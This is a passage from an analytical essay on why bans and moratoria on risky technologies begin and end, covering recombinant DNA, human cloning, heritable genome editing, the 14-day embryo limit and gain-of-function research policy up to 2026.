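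This response works less well for technology. Doctors could measure the benefits of a new treatment in trials, and those benefits might recur every year. If a ban on it led to 1,000 deaths a year, 10,000 people would die in a decade, and many families would know that the treatment could have saved a relative. A ban that lifted once the benefits reached a threshold would limit these losses, but someone would have to judge when that had happened, so supporters of the ban would lose some of the protection of a bright line.

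### Sincerity

People who object to a technology in principle have a reason to argue from safety instead, since more people will listen. Rawls allowed this within limits. He thought citizens had a moral duty to show how public values support the fundamental policies they favour. Under his "wide view", they could introduce religious arguments at any point, as long as they provided suitable public reasons in due course. Someone who believes that genome editing is sinful and dangerous can therefore honestly emphasise the danger. Evans, more tactically, advises scholars to defend the most defensible barrier near their real position. He notes that many Christian theologians would not defend the barrier against heritable changes if they did not fear the slippery slope beyond it.

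Presenting a categorical objection as a safety objection can backfire once the safety problem is fixed. Suppose a campaigner thinks it is always wrong for machines to kill people, but says only that autonomous weapons mistake civilians for soldiers. Engineers spend ten years reducing the error rate, and she then raises a different objection. They will reasonably conclude that no evidence would have satisfied her, and may distrust the next safety warning, even from someone who means it. The public also never got to consider her real reason, which might have persuaded some people.

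People who worry only about errors may use the opposite tactic and say that machines must never take a life, because this sounds firmer. If the weapons become accurate, these objectors must either publicly abandon a principle, which audiences tend to judge harshly in leaders, or keep defending a ban that they privately believe causes deaths. They also make it harder for people with a sincere moral objection to convince others that it is not negotiable.

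### Expert bodies and the narrowing of ethics to safety

Experts sometimes raise only safety concerns because they were asked only about risk, not because they are hiding another objection. Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha criticise this narrow questioning in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an article in Issues in Science and Technology named after a gene-editing method. Their main example is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists recommended rules for research that combines DNA from different organisms. The scientists worried that a dangerous microbe might escape from a laboratory, so they proposed four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. The agenda excluded ethics and biosecurity. The scientists also left out the deliberate release of modified organisms because they felt unable to assess its risks reliably.

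Jasanoff and her co-authors argue that experts narrow public questions to "the risks that scientists know best" and then dismiss other objections as misunderstandings of the science. In their view, the public reopened questions that the Asilomar conference had excluded when conflict later broke out over genetically modified crops, leading to boycotts, wrecked research plots and trade disputes. A broader conference might not have prevented that conflict, because farmers and consumers also had new grievances about patents and corporate power. Still, the example shows that a restriction can satisfy the experts who designed it without resolving other people's objections.

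Evans makes a related criticism of bioethics, the field that advises governments and scientists on the ethics of medicine and biology. He distinguishes "thick" debate about which goals a society should pursue from "thin" debate about how to pursue goals that people already accept, such as relieving suffering. In *What is Bioethics?*, Evans attributes the dominance of thin arguments mainly to the growth of government bureaucracies that wanted ethical advice in the 1970s and 1980s. His research for *Playing God?* found that secular arguments from duty had lost ground along with theological ones, so the decline of religion alone would not explain the change.

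Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, objects that Evans reaches his conclusion partly by definition. Evans does not count people who argue about ultimate goals as bioethicists, which excludes Leon Kass, whom President George W. Bush chose to chair his bioethics council. Wolpe also thinks that public commissions in a liberal democracy should probably leave ultimate goals to newspapers, churches and private conversation. This is close to the argument from public reason. But legislators may treat a commission's finding on safety as a complete answer, and then nobody with the power to decide considers ultimate goals.

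An expert body can avoid this by reporting its moral disagreements. In 2011 Germany's national Ethics Council considered whether to allow doctors to test embryos for genetic disease before implanting them. Eleven members recommended a complete ban, and thirteen favored allowing the tests under strict conditions. Parliament followed the majority, but its members could consider the categorical objection before voting.

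### Consent and authority

Some people object to a technology on the grounds that nobody, including its developers, has the right to impose a grave risk on others without their agreement. John Locke similarly argued that nobody can be subjected to another's political power "without his own consent". This objection is mixed because the principle is permanent, but a restriction based on it can end once the people at risk agree.

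Suppose a chemical plant would have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of poisoning a nearby town. Better valves could reduce the chance to 1 in 100,000, but the company still would not have the right to accept that risk on the town's behalf. The residents might vote to accept the plant in return for independent inspections, compensation and the power to shut it down. Better engineering would make them more likely to agree, and could in theory make the risk too small to require their agreement. But if the company alone could declare that the risk was no longer grave, it would again be deciding for the town.

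Unanimous consent becomes very unlikely when many people share a risk. If each person has a 99.9% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that 1,000 people all agree is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 10,000 people it is about 1 in 22,000. Giving everyone a veto would rule out air travel and power stations, so a body with authority to decide for the group, such as a town council or parliament, usually has to consent on its behalf. Consent may also need renewing. Rawls distinguished the "originating consent" that establishes an authority in Locke's theory from the "joining consent" by which people continue to assess its performance. A parliament could apply the same idea to a risky technology by issuing licences that expire.

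A vote is not always enough to make a decision legitimate. The philosopher Fabienne Peter argues that legitimacy depends on more than respect for the citizens' will, because an elected government may fail to protect its people from a threat such as climate change. A majority could also vote to take a reckless risk that falls mostly on a minority, or on descendants who have no vote.

Consent is hardest to obtain when a risk crosses borders. *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* recounts that the organisers of a 2015 summit on human gene editing called heritable editing irresponsible without both evidence of safety and "broad societal consensus". Campaigners who demand public buy-in before anyone builds superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) face the same problem of deciding whose agreement counts. Saha and colleagues, writing in Trends in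 Biotechnology, argue that calling for consensus is not enough, and propose a global observatory to bring more people into the debate over gene editing. It would aim to improve deliberation, not give policy advice, so governments would still have to agree on who could give consent and how large a majority they would need.

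## The record in gene editing and human cloning

Since the 1970s, biologists and governments have restricted genetic technologies, sometimes because of the risks and sometimes because they thought the act itself was wrong. Scientists paused some gene-splicing experiments over safety alone and resumed most of them within a year. Many countries have banned human cloning on grounds of both safety and dignity, and those bans have lasted. Expert bodies have revised their condition for allowing heritable genome editing several times since 2015, mainly on whether the public has to agree first.

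### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining genetic material from different organisms. One kind would have given bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. The pause was to last until researchers understood the hazards better or could stop the molecules from spreading.

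The Asilomar meeting of February 1975 replaced the pause with containment rules that grew stricter with the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Some local politicians did not want scientists alone to judge the risk. That summer the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents to study the question. After several months the board let the work go ahead with some extra precautions.

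The NIH began relaxing its rules in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Researchers had found that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was hard to turn into a dangerous germ, and no known accident had harmed anyone. The restriction therefore ended in stages as evidence accumulated, which is what the theory of readiness objections predicts. But there was also commercial pressure to relax the rules. Scientists first used bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a drug in 1982.

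### Human cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. She was the only live birth from 277 attempts. President Clinton asked the National Bioethics Advisory Commission for advice, and in June it proposed, on safety grounds alone, a federal ban that would expire after three to five years.

Its successor, the President's Council on Bioethics, added categorical objections in *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002), which called cloning to produce children "not only unsafe but also morally unacceptable". The council feared that parents would come to treat children as products made to a design, and that a cloned child would grow up being compared with the person whose genes she shared. It also doubted that the safety objection could ever lapse, because testing whether cloning was safe for children would require cloning some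 before anyone knew the answer, and the council thought that experiment unethical.

Almost everyone in these debates opposed cloning to produce children, but a moral dispute over cloning embryos for research prevented both a US federal law and a UN treaty. In 2001 and 2003 the US House of Representatives voted to ban all human cloning, including for research. Neither bill passed the Senate, where many members wanted to protect stem-cell research. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against cloning to produce children, but the United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also cover cloning for research. In March 2005 the General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration against all human cloning "incompatible with human dignity", by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

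Individual governments went further. Britain banned reproductive cloning in 2001, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant a cloned embryo. California passed a five-year ban in 1997 and made it permanent in 2002, before it could expire.

Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. The technique has improved only modestly. When Chinese scientists cloned macaque monkeys in 2018, they got two live births from 79 implanted embryos. Few people want a cloned child, and since 2007 researchers have been able to make stem cells that match a patient without cloning embryos. There has therefore been little pressure to lift the bans, so their survival is weak evidence that an appeal to dignity makes a restriction last.

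### How heritable editing differs from treating a patient

Most gene editing in medicine changes somatic cells, the body cells that play no part in reproduction. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) gives the example of Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease. In 2023, Casgevy became the first US-approved therapy based on CRISPR, the best-known editing tool. If a somatic treatment goes wrong, the patient's descendants are unlikely to inherit the damage. A heritable edit can reach every cell of the future child, including those that will become eggs or sperm, and neither the child nor later generations can consent to it.

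CRISPR usually cuts both strands of the DNA and relies on the cell to repair the break. Embryos often repair it badly, sometimes losing a whole chromosome. CRISPR may also edit only some of an embryo's cells, which produces a mosaic of cells with different DNA. Doctors can safely remove only a few cells for testing before they implant an embryo, so they may miss the errors. If 10 cells in a 100-cell embryo carried a harmful change and a doctor tested 5 cells at random, the test would miss all 10 about 58% of the time.

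Few couples need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease, because most can create several embryos by IVF, test them and implant a healthy one. Editing offers something new mainly when every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders that estimated fewer than a dozen such births a year in the United States. A 2020 report estimated that no more than 200 couples in India face this problem with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, but suggested that thousands of couples in sub-Saharan Africa might face it with sickle cell disease.

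The total medical benefit, b in the inequality b > p × L, is therefore small for now. The commercial benefit could be much larger if parents paid for taller or cleverer children. At a 2025 meeting in Berkeley, Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, argued that enhancement was the only real use for heritable editing. Scientists doubt that editing would work for traits such as intelligence, which depend on many genes and on upbringing.

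### The changing exit condition

The organisers of the first international summit on human gene editing, held in Washington in December 2015, wanted both evidence of safety and "broad societal consensus". The demand for consensus gave people with categorical objections some power, since they could withhold agreement however safe editing became. But the organisers did not explain how to measure consensus or who would declare it.

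Fourteen months later, *Human Genome Editing* (2017), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, did not make consensus a condition. It concluded that trials needed caution, but that "caution does not mean they must be prohibited". It would permit trials to prevent serious disease where there was no reasonable alternative, under strict oversight and with continuing public participation. Participation is a much weaker requirement than consensus, because trials could go ahead even if some participants still objected.

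In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A court later revealed that a third edited child had been born, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*. He spent three years in prison and paid a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000. The medical case for the experiment was poor because doctors already had safer ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his children. Foong (2025) recounts in *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* that the Chinese government then changed the law. Implanting an edited embryo has been a crime in China since 2021.

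Most scientists condemned He Jiankui, but they disagreed about what should follow. The organisers of the second summit, where he presented his work in Hong Kong, called it irresponsible but also wrote that it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials. In March 2019 the geneticist Eric Lander and 17 others responded in Nature with *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*, which proposed that governments allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, judged the use justified and established that its citizens broadly agreed.

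Consensus was again a condition, but each nation would now judge whether it had reached its own. The text, reposted by UNAM Global, stated that nations "might well choose different paths". The halt did not cover laboratory research on embryos, so scientists could continue to gather evidence.

The 2019 proposal attracted people who wanted different outcomes. Lander presented the moratorium as time to decide how to proceed. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* supported it on the grounds that careful deliberation would lead to a permanent ban. Both groups can support a moratorium while it lasts, but they will probably disagree when it is due to end.

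BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* reported that the US academies and Britain's Royal Society preferred to set up an international commission. In September 2020 the commission concluded that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could reliably make precise changes without causing unwanted ones. The commission found it "difficult to envision" a test that could confirm this in every cell of an embryo before implantation. It asked each country to hold an extensive public dialogue before deciding, but did not ask for consensus.

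The third summit's organisers, in London in 2023, said that safety evidence was still lacking and that societal discussion and policy debate had not been "concluded". Requiring debate to conclude was also weaker than the 2015 condition, because debate could conclude with a narrow vote in parliament.

In May 2025 three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year moratorium. One of them, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, gave three reasons in its announcement: insufficient evidence of safety, few uses that other therapies could not serve, and "the absence of global ethical consensus" (ISCT, 2025). Global consensus was a broader demand than Lander's, which was for consensus only within a country.

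The moratorium's ten-year length came from an estimate of technical progress. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), the gene-therapy researcher Bruce Levine predicted that scientists would lack the tools to make editing safe "for at least the next 10 years". BioNews noted that the moratorium has no legal force. The sponsors also had a commercial reason to want it. They represent companies and scientists who edit somatic cells, and they warned that a premature attempt at heritable editing could damage the whole field's credibility.

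Six months later, start-ups were claiming that the technology was ready. The three organisations replied in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) that heritable editing must stay off limits until there was robust governance, a compelling medical need and "multigenerational safety validation". Consensus was again missing from the conditions, and the safety standard was stricter, as the organisations now wanted data from several generations of monkeys and other primates. Macaques take about four years to mature, so following an edited animal, its offspring and their offspring to adulthood would take around 13 years, longer than the moratorium.

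In the reaffirmation, the organisations also called heritable editing "ethically indefensible" and a threat to human dignity, and warned that ethical concerns would remain even after the primate studies. This moved them towards a mix of readiness and categorical objections just as companies began to contest the readiness objection. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) returned to medical need, safety and unresolved ethical and governance concerns.

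Every version of the condition required safety, but none set a maximum failure rate. Primate studies would not settle whether the procedure is safe. The biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha told Scientific American that "the real safety involves the birth and long-term follow-up of the child". Nobody can collect that evidence until the restriction is lifted, so regulators who demand it in advance face the same problem the President's Council found with cloning.

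### Rules with no exit condition

The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on human rights and biomedicine that opened for signature in 1997, contains a categorical rule. Article 13 permits changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. These limits apply however safe the procedure is. About thirty countries have ratified the treaty, though Britain and Germany have not.

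The convention provides for periodic review in light of scientific developments. A Council of Europe committee finished re-examining Article 13 in 2022 and decided that the conditions for changing it were not met. It only clarified the wording, for example by confirming that the article does not forbid laboratory research. The prohibition continues unless governments negotiate and accept an amendment, so this outcome does not show that they still hold the principle behind it.

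UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee also appealed to dignity in October 2015, two months before the first summit. It warned that heritable changes would "jeopardize the inherent and therefore equal dignity of all human beings" and renew eugenics. But it asked governments for a moratorium at least until the procedures were shown to be safe and effective. Readers could take its position as either permanent opposition to heritable editing or a call to wait for better evidence.

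Britain has already allowed one kind of heritable change. Its law forbids implanting embryos with altered DNA, but in 2008 Parliament left room for an exception to prevent mitochondrial diseases. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry a small amount of DNA. After several scientific reviews, Parliament voted in 2015 to let doctors combine a couple's nuclear DNA with healthy mitochondria from a donor's egg. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children. The government maintained that this was not genetic modification because the nuclear DNA stayed the same. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in 2025.

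### Why the line between body cells and heritable cells weakened

Early critics of human genetic engineering condemned it as an attempt to control human evolution. Scientists and ethicists then distinguished somatic changes from heritable ones, which let them defend experiments on patients while keeping heritable changes off limits. John Evans attributes the weakening of the line between the two to a change in the values people brought to the debate.

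The line weakened once people judged editing on both sides of it mainly by whether it would relieve suffering and respect people's choices. By those values, editing an embryo that carries a fatal disease differs from treating a sick patient mainly in its risk. Better technology can reduce that risk, so the line became what Evans calls a speed bump, which delays embryo editing without ruling it out.

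A simpler explanation is that the prohibition at first denied no family a treatment, because nobody could edit a human embryo with useful precision before scientists adapted CRISPR for gene editing in 2012. Within three years, expert bodies began writing conditions for its use. Both explanations are probably partly right. The new technology explains why the question became urgent in 2015, and Evans's account explains why the experts answered it with a list of safety criteria.

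### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Many countries forbid scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the limit in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the start of the body's layout, appears around day 14. After this an embryo rarely splits into twins, so some people think an individual begins to exist then. Warnock also wanted a limit that was easy to count and enforce. People who thought embryos had full moral status from conception rejected the compromise, as did some who thought embryos had none.

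For decades the 14-day limit prevented very little, because embryos died in the dish after about a week. In 2016 teams in Britain and the United States kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed growing embryos beyond 14 days from its guidelines' list of prohibited work. It proposed that regulators could consider such experiments case by case if their country's public supported them and its law allowed them.

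Britain's fertility regulator has since recommended a limit of 28 days, which would require a change in the law. Supporters point out that little is known about the third and fourth weeks of development, when many miscarriages and birth defects begin, and that researchers can study later stages using tissue from terminated pregnancies. Between 1984 and 2021, the benefit of research beyond 14 days rose while the embryo's moral status stayed the same, and scientists who had accepted the limit for decades began asking for a new one. The 14-day limit has still lasted longer in law than in professional guidelines, perhaps because legislators would have to reopen an argument about embryos that many would rather avoid.

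### Start-ups and new results in 2026

Preventive, Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics were among the American start-ups considering editing embryos to be used in pregnancies in 2025. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, one of whom, Cathy Tie, launched Origin Genomics to correct genes that cause severe inherited diseases. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, describes the new company's aim as proving that the benefits outweigh the risks. The company has therefore accepted the readiness objection and is trying to answer it. In KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies*, the Stanford law professor Henry Greely similarly counted Preventive's founder among those who would accept editing if it were proven safe enough.

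The latest experiments do not meet that condition. Two teams have used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. In June 2026 the University of Cambridge announced that its scientists had used the method to study how embryos develop. It noted that clinical use is illegal in Britain and would first require extensive safety testing and "broad public debate and support". A team at Columbia University, led by Dieter Egli, edited genes linked to cholesterol and blood disorders. In some experiments the intended edit appeared in every cell.

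In June, Egli's team released an early version of its paper that, according to Scientific American, reported no large deletions in the edited embryos. In the version Nature published on 9 September, the team reported some, though far fewer than with CRISPR. Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of "Precise" Gene Editing in Human Embryos* also describes mosaic embryos and unpredictable changes elsewhere in the DNA. Egli concluded that safe clinical use was "currently not possible". His colleague Stepan Jerabek suggested that some of the danger might be inherent, since "in order to edit a gene, you first have to damage DNA".

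Even so, some scientists feared that the experiment would weaken the restriction. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, said that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American universities, and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Egli disagreed because his results showed the dangers. Both could be right, because the paper provides evidence against clinical use but also makes editing human embryos more familiar.

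In the United States, the main legal obstacle to trials of heritable embryo editing is a paragraph of about 100 words that Congress has attached to spending bills every year for about a decade. Drug trials can normally begin 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives an application, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only stopped the FDA from reviewing applications, trials could have started by default. The paragraph therefore bars the FDA from accepting an application that involves heritable changes to embryos and, as the FDA Law Blog's *Riders on the Storm Part 1* explains, prevents any such application from taking effect.

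The provision gives no reason for the restriction and no condition for lifting it, and it lapses unless Congress renews it. In 2019 the Democratic chairman of the responsible subcommittee removed it from a draft bill, then accepted its return as a safeguard until other committees dealt with the issue (Roll Call, *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research*, 2019). The House Appropriations Committee kept it in the fiscal 2027 bill, which the House narrowly passed in June 2026 (Heller, *House OKs Agriculture spending bill with 'modest' cuts*, 2026). The sunset clause has so far preserved the restriction, because renewal takes only a paragraph in a bill that Congress has to pass anyway.

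A company could also go abroad. Preventive has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, according to press reports cited by Undark. In October 2026 Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson called for international standards with credible oversight before anyone uses the technique in patients (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026)). National rules can also be unsettled, as in South Africa. Its research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines, withdrew it in 2025 after complaints about the lack of consultation, and began a national dialogue in October 2026 (Wits University, *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026)).

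Supporters of embryo editing can already cite polls as evidence of public agreement. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. But in 16 of those countries, majorities also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. A government that had promised to wait for consensus could use the same survey to argue that consensus exists or that it doesn't.

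Other supporters are trying to remove particular objections. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that methods for reversing an edit would undermine the case for prohibition, according to *Reversible Germline Editing Framework* (2026). Reversibility would help answer the objection that mistakes would be passed down indefinitely, but not the objection that parents should not design their children.

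### Grounds, judges and outcomes

Restrictions on recombinant DNA research were justified by concerns about safety, and those on human cloning first by concerns about safety and then about dignity. Expert bodies have opposed heritable gene editing mainly because it is unsafe and society has not settled whether to allow it, whereas the Oviedo Convention forbids it outright. The 14-day limit on embryo research rests on a compromise about the moral status of embryos.

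Scientists could lift the 1974 pause once they understood the hazards or could contain them. The 1997 commission wanted Congress to reconsider cloning after a few years, but later appeals to dignity included no condition for lifting a restriction. The conditions for allowing heritable editing have always included safety and, at different times, consensus, dialogue, medical need or governance. Article 13 and the 14-day limit include no conditions for ending them, though legislators and treaty members can amend them.

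Scientists and the NIH judged when recombinant DNA research was safe enough, and residents also had a say in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Legislatures decided on cloning and the 14-day limit on embryo research. Nobody has clear authority to decide when the world is ready for heritable gene editing, so expert committees issue opinions while national governments keep or change their own laws.

Most controls on recombinant DNA ended because the evidence was reassuring and the technology had commercial promise. Weak demand has helped to preserve the cloning bans. Heritable editing remains restricted because it is still unsafe, few patients need it, and Congress keeps renewing the spending provision that restricts it. The 14-day limit on embryo research faced little challenge until scientists could grow embryos that long, and it now depends on legislators' reluctance to reopen the question.

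Defenders of the recombinant DNA rules argued only from safety and gave up most of the rules when the evidence changed. American opponents of cloning added an objection based on dignity to their safety objection within five years, although the technique had not become safe. The sponsors of the 2025 moratorium on heritable editing kept their safety objection but put more weight on dignity once companies claimed to be ready. Many scientists who had accepted the 14-day limit on embryo research stopped defending it when it began to block their experiments.

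## The record in gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or enhanced properties. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as engineering bacteria to produce a drug. The dispute concerns experiments that could make a pathogen deadlier, more contagious or harder to treat. Flu researchers paused some of this work in 2012, and the US government suspended funding for it in 2014 and again in 2025, each time because of the risk. In July 2026 the government prohibited federal funding for the experiments it considers most dangerous.

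### An argument about risk and benefit

In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Supporters thought the experiments would show health officials which changes to look for in wild viruses and help them prepare vaccines. Critics replied that safer methods could provide most of this knowledge, and that an accident, or a terrorist using the published results, could start a pandemic.

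Both sides disputed the terms of the inequality b > p × L. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, estimated p from the record of high-containment laboratories in the United States, which had about 2 accidental infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. They estimated a 5% to 60% chance that one infection with a contagious new flu would start a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 that one laboratory doing this work would start a pandemic in a given year. Since such a pandemic could kill tens of millions of people or far more, they calculated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

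Fouchier answered that these averages did not describe his own laboratory, which took many extra precautions, including vaccinating its staff. He estimated that an infection there would spread to other people less than once in 33 billion years. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure is more than three million times higher than his.

Most critics of gain-of-function research raise a readiness objection. They would have no reason to object if a laboratory could guarantee that neither the virus nor the knowledge of how to make it would ever escape. Hardly anyone in the dispute thinks altering a virus is wrong in itself. Some critics also raise the mixed objection that people around the world never agreed to the risk.

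### The flu researchers' pause

In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in work on making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the research and describe their precautions, and to let governments review their policies. They set an end date for the pause but no safety standard that the work had to meet.

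The pause lasted a year because governments took longer than 60 days to review their rules. In January 2013 the researchers declared that their aims had been achieved in some countries and nearly achieved in others. They asked scientists with US funding to wait for American rules, which followed in February. These rules allowed funding for such experiments only if, among other conditions, no safer method could answer the same question.

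Nobody had shown in the meantime that an accident was less likely than the critics feared. The researchers had promised discussion and better rules, and they decided for themselves when there had been enough of both.

### The funding pause of 2014

Three laboratory accidents came to light in the United States in the summer of 2014. Dozens of government workers may have been exposed to live anthrax, a laboratory shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of the accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made assurances about containment harder to believe.

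On 17 October the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more contagious through the air, in mammals. It asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, based on a study of risks and benefits and on advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. This exit condition was clearer than the one the flu researchers had set, but it was still procedural, since officials had to commission a study and write a policy but did not have to find that the risk was below any particular level.

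The pause was also less than complete. It affected 21 projects, and the NIH later let 10 of them continue.

The consulting firm Gryphon Scientific published the study in December 2015. It ran to more than 1,000 pages and mostly compared altered viruses with natural ones, because there was too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes to estimate the absolute risk. This comparison can identify the more dangerous experiments but can't show whether p × L exceeds b for any of them.

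In May 2016, the advisory board reported that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies was risky enough to need extra oversight, and it recommended reviewing those before funding them. It also concluded that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify their risks. It left reviewers to identify those studies case by case.

In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, and a committee in its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services, began reviewing proposals to make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous. The government had met its condition after a little over three years. But the committee could review only projects that funding agencies sent it, and by 2021 it had considered three.

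### How COVID-19 changed the politics

COVID-19 first spread in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a laboratory that collected and altered bat coronaviruses, partly with NIH money. American intelligence agencies have disagreed about whether the virus came from that laboratory or from wild or farmed animals, and most have had low confidence in their conclusions. In June 2025 a World Health Organization expert group found that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not shared the necessary data.

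The suspicion alone turned a specialist dispute into a partisan one. Republican senators accused the NIH of funding gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and NIH officials denied it, partly because they used the narrow definition from the 2017 rules. In December 2022 Congress restricted funding for research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries such as China. In 2023 Florida banned research that enhances such pathogens.

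None of this settled the risk estimate, and even proof of where the virus came from might not. If it came from animals, laboratories would have a cleaner record, but a clean record proves little about the risk of rare disasters. If laboratories had completed 1,000 laboratory-years of this work without starting a pandemic, the risk could still, by the 3/n rule, be as high as 3 in 1,000 per laboratory-year, above Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate. Ruling out their lowest estimate would take about 30,000 laboratory-years without one.

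If the virus came from a laboratory, accidents would look more likely, but gain-of-function research would not necessarily be to blame, since a worker could have caught an unaltered virus from a sample. Fouchier could also reply that the Wuhan laboratory lacked his precautions. The pandemic killed around 15 million people in its first two years, which gave the public a much clearer idea of L but has so far revealed little about p.

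### From the 2024 policy to the 2025 order

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader review policy, due to take effect a year later. The policy set up oversight with no end date and did not itself halt any research. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, criticised it for letting agencies such as the NIH decide which of the experiments they funded needed the stricter review.

The policy never came into force, because President Trump signed an executive order replacing it on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes it as introduced "and then quickly rescinded". Two days after the order, the NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", according to its *Implementation Update*. In June the agency announced that it would end such projects in countries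 of concern and suspend the rest "at least until implementation of the new policy", according to a notice quoted by the University of Maine.

The order gave officials 120 days, until early September 2025, to write that policy. They finished it more than ten months late. The suspension had no end date of its own, so it continued, and scientists whose work might have turned out to be harmless had to keep waiting.

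### The prohibition of July 2026

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and officials released it on 28 July. It prohibits federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection
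- making it more stable or contagious
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Press reports have described mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules) as one of the prohibited classes. In the text, it appears in a footnote to the outcome about making an agent more harmful.

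An experiment with one of these outcomes falls under the ban only if it also "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy's example is an outbreak that sends so many people to hospital that the health system stops working properly. Research that might meet the definition counts as "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, and agencies may fund it once a new review body has confirmed that it falls outside the definition. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign institution or person on a list of concern. However, Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology.

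The review body is to include specialists in fields such as microbiology, ethics and law enforcement, and normally has 90 days to make a recommendation. Federal agencies set it up, officials sit on it, and the agency that wants to fund the research makes the final decision, although the policy calls the body independent. Reason had pointed out that truly separate oversight would need an act of Congress.

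Scientists must stop work and report within 24 hours if an experiment may have fallen under the ban. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded laboratories, because the government concluded it would need new legislation to stop them.

Agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance on applying the policy, though another passage in the text allows 180. On 16 November Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, still listed the guidance as pending, and there was no public sign of it by early December. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay on hold until both the guidance and the review body exist. About 40 projects remained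 paused in September, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网.

### Categorical in form, but not in its reasons

A rule is categorical in form if it forbids a whole class of acts without case-by-case judgment. It is categorical in its reasons if its defenders think those acts are wrong whatever the consequences. A ban on driving after any alcohol, for example, is categorical only in form.

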